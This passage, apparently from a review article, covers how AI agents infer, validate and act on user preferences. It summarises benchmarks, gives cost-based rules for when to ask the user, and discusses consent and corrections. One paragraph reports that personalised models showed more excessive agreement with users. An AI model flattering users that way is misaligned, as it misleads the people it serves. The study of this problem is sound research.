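Choosing the right setting didn't guarantee the right behaviour either. One assistant correctly chose to hide its reasoning, then gave three reasons in its reply under the heading "Why that day:". Five of the 30 settings were especially hard to follow, including hidden reasoning and terse replies. When assistants received the true preference, they chose these five settings correctly 96% of the time, but the judge rated only 59% of the replies as following the setting well. Testing the preference wouldn't catch these errors, because the preference was correct.

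### A minimum test plan

None of these three benchmarks compares an agent with and without a validation step. They show where errors arise, but a developer needs a further experiment to find out whether a check removes them.

The experiment should switch off one check at a time and change nothing else. The versions with and without the check should start from the same inferred components and have access to the same user examples. The PREFINE comparison didn't provide equal access, because only its verifier had access to the whole history. Starting from the same components also removes much of the random variation between runs, which matters when the expected gain is only a point or two.

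The developer should then count two kinds of mistake, true components that the check removed and false ones that it kept. A single score can hide both. Suppose a user has four true preferences, and the agent has inferred all four along with four false ones. The table gives the overlap between the true and the inferred set, as in PICK UP:

| Check | True components kept | False components kept | Overlap |
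|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 / 8 = 0.50 |
| Lenient | 4 | 2 | 4 / 6 = 0.67 |
| Strict | 2 | 0 | 2 / 4 = 0.50 |

The strict check removed every false component and half of the true ones, but it seems to have had no effect when measured by overlap. That could explain why overlap barely changed when Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues added validation to PREDICT in PICK UP, or their check may have removed very few components. In PICK UP, a program could count exactly how many false components the check kept and how many true ones it removed. For writing tasks, people would have to label at least a sample of the components, and the model that inferred them shouldn't do the labelling.

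The test should also include users with no preferences. Every user in PLUME and PICK UP has four, so neither test penalizes a method for always finding some. A PICK UP user who is neutral toward everything would walk straight to the goal and collect whatever lay on the way, so any like or dislike that passed validation would be false. For writing, the developer could have a language model produce five emails with no instructions about style, then run the whole method on them. If six components pass validation on average, a real user's description probably also contains several false ones.

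Finally, the developer can test the check with the control from AdaptArena, inferring components from one user's emails and validating them against another user's. A check that responds to the evidence should reject most of the distinctive components. If it keeps nearly as many as it did with the first user's emails, the judge is approving components because they sound plausible, whatever the emails contain.

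## Deciding whether to act, ask or drop the preference

A preference can pass every test and still not apply to the task. Someone who really does like cheap flights may need the next plane home for a funeral, whatever it costs. So before acting, the agent has to judge whether the preference applies to this task, and then whether it is sure enough to go ahead without asking.

### Relevance to the task

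Assistants often retrieve stored preferences by their similarity to the request, but similarity is a poor predictor of whether a preference applies. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for audio to help them sleep. The assistant finds a stored preference for music with a strong rhythm and recommends fast tracks.

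The RPEval benchmark pairs a request with a preference, and the model has to decide whether to ignore the preference, treat it as one consideration or let it determine the answer. When ignoring the preference was correct, people did so 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for Qwen2.5 7B, even though the prompt included an instruction to judge whether the preference applied. With several preferences to sort at once, people got all of them right 73% of the time and the models 2% to 6%. A long list of validated components can therefore cause problems even if every one is true, as it did for the web agents in AdaptArena.

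Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but the smallest of the four did worst. Their remedy is to have the model consider how the user would have phrased the request under each possible intention:

P(intention | request, preference) ∝ P(request | intention, preference) × P(intention | preference)

Suppose 60% of this user's music requests are for a strong rhythm and 40% are for calm music. A user who wanted a strong rhythm would ask for "something to help me sleep" perhaps 1% of the time, and one who wanted calm music would ask for it 20% of the time. When the user makes that request, the chance that they want a strong rhythm is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.08), or about 7%, so the agent should leave the preference for rhythm out. The method fixed about 80% of the known bad cases from a commercial assistant, but that figure doesn't measure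 whether the method also broke answers that had been fine.

The problem appears in more than one benchmark. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a user profile, retrieved memories or both. On average, irrelevant personal references worsened by 45.9%, the narrowing of suggestions by 41.7% and excessive agreement with the user by 61.7%. A model could answer the test questions without knowing the user, so the figures leave out most of the benefits of personalisation.

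*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured both sides by asking the people concerned. In this study, 87 participants built profiles from their own ChatGPT accounts and compared pairs of answers to questions they had really asked. One answer in each pair used their memories and the other didn't. The researchers also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use the memories:

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | No difference |
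|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

As the model personalised more, the rate at which people preferred the result fell from 43.3% to 34.6%. That drop is only about two standard errors if the 821 judgments were evenly divided among the instructions, and the researchers had picked the pairs in which memories changed the answer most. Still, even the cautious instruction gave personalisation hardly any advantage. An LLM judge can't easily replace the user here, because the judges in the study chose the personalised answer much more often than people did.

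### A rule for acting

Once a preference seems relevant, the agent can compare the cost of a question with the expected cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that acting on the preference is right for this task, L the cost of a mistake and c the cost of asking. The agent should proceed without asking if

(1 - p) × L < c

which is the same as p > 1 - c / L. The probability has to cover relevance as well as truth. If the agent is 95% sure that a preference is true and 80% sure that a true preference would apply here, p is only 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%.

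Suppose the user takes half a minute to answer a question. A wrong greeting in a draft email takes one minute to fix, so the agent should act without asking only if p, the probability that it inferred the preference correctly, is above 1 - 0.5 / 1, or 50%. A wrong hotel booking takes the user twenty minutes to cancel and rebook, so p must be above 1 - 0.5 / 20, or 97.5%.

The table shows two estimates of how many user examples it would take to get there, both for an unbroken run of confirmations. The cautious one uses the 95% lower bound, which is 55% after five confirmations out of five. The generous one treats every rate as equally likely at the start, which gives an average estimate of (n + 1) / (n + 2) after n confirmations.

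| Mistake | Confidence needed | Confirmations needed (cautious) | Confirmations needed (generous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong greeting, 1 minute | over 50% | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong hotel, 20 minutes | over 97.5% | 119 | 39 |

A handful of emails can justify the greeting, but almost nobody has 39 comparable hotel bookings. Both estimates also assume that the examples are independent, so ten economy flights booked under an employer's travel policy wouldn't count as ten independent examples.

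The agent can often reduce the harm a mistake would do instead of trying to become more certain. If it picks a hotel with free cancellation and tells the user straight away, a wrong choice might waste two minutes instead of twenty, so 75% confidence is enough.

The agent can also drop the preference for this task. If the preference is true, the user then gets a result they like less, a loss of B. The expected losses are (1 - p) × L for acting on the preference, c for asking and p × B for dropping it, and the agent should choose the option with the lowest. For example, the agent may be 50% confident that the user who bought heavy metal tickets wants a hotel near a rock venue. Acting on that guess loses 0.5 × 20 = 10 minutes on average. If a true fan would value the location at only half a minute of effort, dropping the preference loses 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 minutes on average. That is less than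 the half-minute the question takes, so the agent should book a good hotel without asking or considering the venue.

Irreversible actions raise the threshold above what an agent can reach by inference. Suppose a non-refundable flight costs €400 and the user values an hour at €30, so a wrong booking loses the equivalent of 800 minutes. The agent would need p > 99.94%, and no realistic number of past flights can supply that, so it has to ask the user. The same applies to an email that the user can't take back or a payment to a stranger, where even the harm from a mistake is hard to estimate.

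### Methods for deciding when to ask

The rule needs a probability, but a language model's assessment of its own claims is unreliable. There is only poor evidence that telling the model to think about its uncertainty before each step helps.

*ACCORD* (2026) tested it in 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios with a simulated user, who reveals some preferences only when asked. A standard agent writes a short rationale and then acts. A second version, UncReAct, must first declare whether it has any uncertainty that it should raise with the user. The scores below are the share of preferences satisfied, with unfinished tasks counted as zero:

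| Model | Shopping, standard | Shopping, UncReAct | Travel, standard | Travel, UncReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.1% | 71.5% | 81.0% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.5% | 69.3% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.9% | 62.9% | 63.0% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.0% | 60.5% | 80.2% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.4% | 39.4% | 58.3% | 7.8% |

The extra step made no consistent difference to the three stronger models. The two weaker ones asked so many questions that they often ran out of turns, and Llama finished only 22.5% of its travel tasks, down from 95.7%. Claude asked the user for more, averaging 7.5 messages instead of 4.5 in completed travel tasks, with almost no benefit, although the paper says the step barely changed how the agents behaved.

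A more successful approach relies on the agent's track record. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, introduce CLIPR, which works as follows:

1. The agent looks at some typical requests and finds the attributes on which the options differ, such as hot or cold drinks. It asks only about those and turns the answers into a short list of rules.
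2. It applies the rules and records how often the user accepts its choices. It considers another question only when accuracy in the latest batch falls unusually far below the average.
3. It may then propose a change to the rules, but it adopts the change only if the new rules do at least as well on the decisions it has already made.

Thirty people tried CLIPR, CIPHER and GATE on kitchen tasks. GATE asks open questions and keeps the raw conversation instead of writing rules. On familiar tasks, CLIPR made the right choice 84.0% of the time, GATE 69.5% and CIPHER 61.4%. On unfamiliar tasks, CLIPR scored 87.3%, GATE 85.3% and CIPHER 80.5%, and CLIPR's lead over GATE was no longer significant. Writing the answers down as rules clearly helped on familiar tasks, and participants also found that CLIPR took less effort.

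The check in step 3 is a form of validation. When Hyk and Saisubramanian had a simulated user give deliberately misleading answers, the check rejected 25 of the 33 resulting rule changes, and accuracy was 2 to 11 points higher than without it. But the check uses the same decisions that prompted the change, so it has the leak described earlier for PREDICT and PROSE. The published algorithm also restarts its list of past decisions after each accepted change, so a later change could undo an older rule without failing the check. And CLIPR takes up the user's time, because they must accept or correct every decision.

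An agent can also ask now about a preference it will need later. A question takes the same time however often the agent uses the answer, so asking is more worthwhile when the preference will govern many tasks. If the agent is 90% confident and a mistake takes one minute to fix, acting without asking loses the user 0.1 minutes on average, which doesn't justify a half-minute question. Over ten emails, if the user keeps fixing the same mistake by hand, the expected loss is a full minute, which is longer than the question takes. In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) express this trade-off as the expected benefit in future tasks minus the burden of asking.

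They also measured whether agents do this. Their benchmark has 20 invented users with 284 hidden rules, such as avoiding crowded events. The agent first helps each user with everyday tasks and may ask about anything. Later the user goes offline, and the agent must make decisions that depend on those rules. Eight models got 15.0% to 23.7% of these decisions right by default and 82.5% to 96.7% when given the relevant rule. Telling the models they could ask about lasting preferences, or requiring one such question per session, closed at most 15.5% of the gap.

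The main obstacle was what the models asked about, rather than when they asked. When seven of the models did ask about once a session, only 6.0% to 10.4% of their questions concerned one of the hidden rules. This is partly due to the design, because the users never hint at their rules and each rule goes against what a helpful agent would do by default. An agent that has inferred a preference from past behaviour is in a better position because it already has a specific claim to ask about, even if that claim is false.

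### Users without a settled preference

All of these methods assume that the user knows the answer. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that users often don't, because people form many preferences only while they are choosing. A first-time hiker can state a budget for boots but has no view on how deep the tread should be. Asking again won't help until the hiker has seen some boots or heard what a deeper tread is for.

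In one study, 25 people were asked about ten features of a sweater, such as price, neckline and material. For each feature, they could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. None answered all ten without help. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

These percentages count any preference a participant wrote down, whether or not the person would act on it or give the same answer next week. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides some evidence on how stable preferences are. Ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called their choice much better and 59% when they had called it only slightly better.

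Saracay and colleagues also built CoShop, a benchmark in which simulated shoppers form preferences in this way while choosing clothes, films or books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences. When shoppers had to form their preferences during a conversation of up to five turns, they ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. No model exceeded 56% in any of the three categories. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but almost never explained anything.

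The objection is strongest for unfamiliar purchases. When a user is buying their first pair of hiking boots, the agent has no held-out examples to test against, so it should store nothing until the user has made a choice. By contrast, someone who has signed messages with their first name for years has a habit that the agent can test, even if they have never thought about it.

Unreliable answers also change the rule for acting. If the user's answer is right only 90% of the time, asking about the hotel takes an average of 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.5 minutes, not 0.5. The confidence needed to proceed without asking then falls from 97.5% to 87.5%. The agent still shouldn't buy non-refundable flights on a guess, because a booking needs the user's permission as well as an accurate prediction. But it has more reason to ask better questions that give the user real options to choose from.

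The agent should choose carefully which options it shows, because they can influence what the user prefers. If it shows an undecided user only three cheap flights, the user may well settle on "cheap", and the agent will then confirm a preference it helped create. This is less likely if the options differ on the point in question and at least one goes against the agent's guess.

### Showing the preference to the user

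A user can judge an inferred preference much more easily with its evidence and consequences in view. For a thrifty traveller, the agent might show this:

> **Preference:** cheaper flights on personal trips
> **Evidence for:** economy to Lisbon in March and to Porto in June
> **Evidence against:** business class to Rome in May
> **Effect on this booking:** the 6:40 flight for €62 instead of the 10:15 for €95

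The examples let the user spot a cause the agent couldn't know about, such as an employer having paid for the Lisbon trip. The last line may matter most, because many people would agree that they like cheap flights but refuse to get up at four in the morning to save €33. For a writing preference, the agent can show the user two short drafts, one with the component and one without.

Letting users edit such claims usually improves predictions, but not always. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, asked 450 people to make 20 choices in moral dilemmas and 449 people to choose between films 20 times. Some participants also saw three inferred preferences after each choice. They could either keep or remove each one, or place it on a five-point scale that for films ran from "skip" to "love". The table shows how much this feedback improved predictions of choices that the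 model hadn't trained on:

| Type of editing | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | -0.7 points |
| Five-point scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

In all four cases, participants preferred the summary of their preferences that used their edits. With films, this included people who could only keep or remove inferences, even though their summary predicted their choices no better than it did before their edits. A user's approval is good evidence, but it doesn't replace testing on held-out examples. If someone approves "likes slow, emotional films" and keeps choosing action films, the agent should point out the mismatch and ask which to follow, rather than quietly overrule either one.

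Editing helped most when the model had only a few choices to learn from. This is a reason to show the user an inferred preference early, before the agent bases other guesses on it.

Some users won't want the agent to keep an inferred preference, even a correct one. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own chats, covering relationships and personality as well as preferences. Most people were curious rather than upset, and average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 1.74 for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising.

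Participants rated 166 of the inferences as accurate, but considered 23 of these not useful for the system to know. Other inferences were obviously wrong given the evidence. One participant had brainstormed ideas for an "acting for business" class, and the system inferred an interest in acting. Another complained, "I only asked you one time," after the system treated a single request as a lasting habit.

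Consent also depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 when ChatGPT's provider used it to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. The last figure matters for an agent that books travel, because a booking form can pass an inference to an airline or hotel without the user noticing. Several participants wanted to approve each action by outside tools. This is the closest evidence available on what users want when the stakes are high, but it is weak because the sample was small and familiar with AI, and about half of the participants found outside tools too abstract to distinguish from advertising.

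Monteiro and colleagues recommend that users be able to accept or reject each new inference before the system uses it, and later correct it, restrict who can use it or let it expire. They also recognise that constant requests for permission would wear people out. As a compromise under the rule for acting, the agent can list harmless writing preferences on a page that users visit when they like, and ask in advance about anything that is sensitive, could cost real money or would reach another company.

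### After a correction

When the user corrects the agent, the agent has to work out what to change. "Find me somewhere quieter" could apply to one weekend or to every hotel from now on. The request could also stem from the false belief about heavy metal, so the agent should check which component influenced the booking and show it to the user before adding a new rule.

Storing the correction isn't enough to change what the agent does. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, took 19 coding tasks from one person's past sessions with coding agents and checked whether six models followed the preferences that the person had already had to explain. On average, the models complied as follows:

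| What the agent had | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by a standard memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with a defined scope and an explicit check | 70.1% |

Picking out the relevant rules made no difference here, but checking the result did. Agents often repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. These were one person's preferences, with only 29 checks, so the exact figures may not carry over to other users.

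TellOnce, the method built on this finding, turns each lasting correction into a rule with a scope, conditions and exceptions. Where it can, it also writes a check for the rule, such as one that looks for temporary files left at the end of a task. Before using the check, it generates examples that obey the rule, break it or fall outside it. A separate model call labels these examples without access to the intended answers, and TellOnce activates the check only if the labels match those answers and the check gets every example right. During later tasks, a failed check can block an action or send the work back for revision.

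Zhou and colleagues compared TellOnce with other memory methods on two benchmarks, using three simulated users and no further corrections. On ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol broke a preference in 39.2% of rounds with TellOnce and 81.5% with the best competing method. On travel planning, the figures were 12.6% and 15.6%. Task scores hardly changed. Given the same rules as plain text without checks, the model broke a preference in 55.5% of ClawArena rounds, so the checks account for a good part of the gain.

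None of this shows whether the agent has understood the correction, and a check can perfectly enforce the wrong rule. If the user wanted a quieter hotel only for one weekend with a baby, TellOnce could reject lively hotels for years. To test the new rule, the agent needs either another hotel booking or the user to confirm when the rule applies.

### When to test a preference again

Preferences also change, and the methods above offer little help with this. CLIPR assumes that preferences stay the same. Zhou and colleagues evaluated updates mainly in controlled tests of individual components, not in long use with a user whose preferences keep changing.

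How long an agent can rely on a preference depends on what it wants to do with it. Suppose the agent is 99% sure of a preference today and there is a 0.5% chance each month that the user's taste changes. After n months without new evidence, its confidence is 0.99 × 0.995ⁿ. That falls below 97.5% in the fourth month, so the agent should check before it books the hotel that would take twenty minutes to change. It takes more than eleven years to fall below 50%, the threshold for the one-minute slip. The monthly rate is invented and would differ between a sign-off and a diet, but the agent can reasonably stop relying on the same preference for bookings long before it does for drafts.

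Some events call for a new test of a preference, regardless of when it was last tested. If the agent has used a preference only for drafts and is about to use it for a purchase, the old evidence may not meet the higher threshold. A new job or a new child can change many preferences at once. A change of language model also calls for a new test. Hyk and Saisubramanian found that rules written by one model often worked well for another, but results varied between models and tasks.

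The agent should also check a preference again when its predictions start to fail. CLIPR considers asking a new question when accuracy falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below its average. If accuracy averages 85% with a standard deviation of 5 points, a batch below 77.5% would meet that condition. This catches a sudden change but could miss a gradual one, because a slow decline also lowers the average. Comparing the latest results with those from when the user last confirmed the preference would avoid that.

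A single contrary choice is weak evidence that a preference has changed, given how often people in the three-day retest reversed their own judgments. The agent can lower its confidence and wait for the next example if a mistake would be minor, or ask the user if it would be serious.
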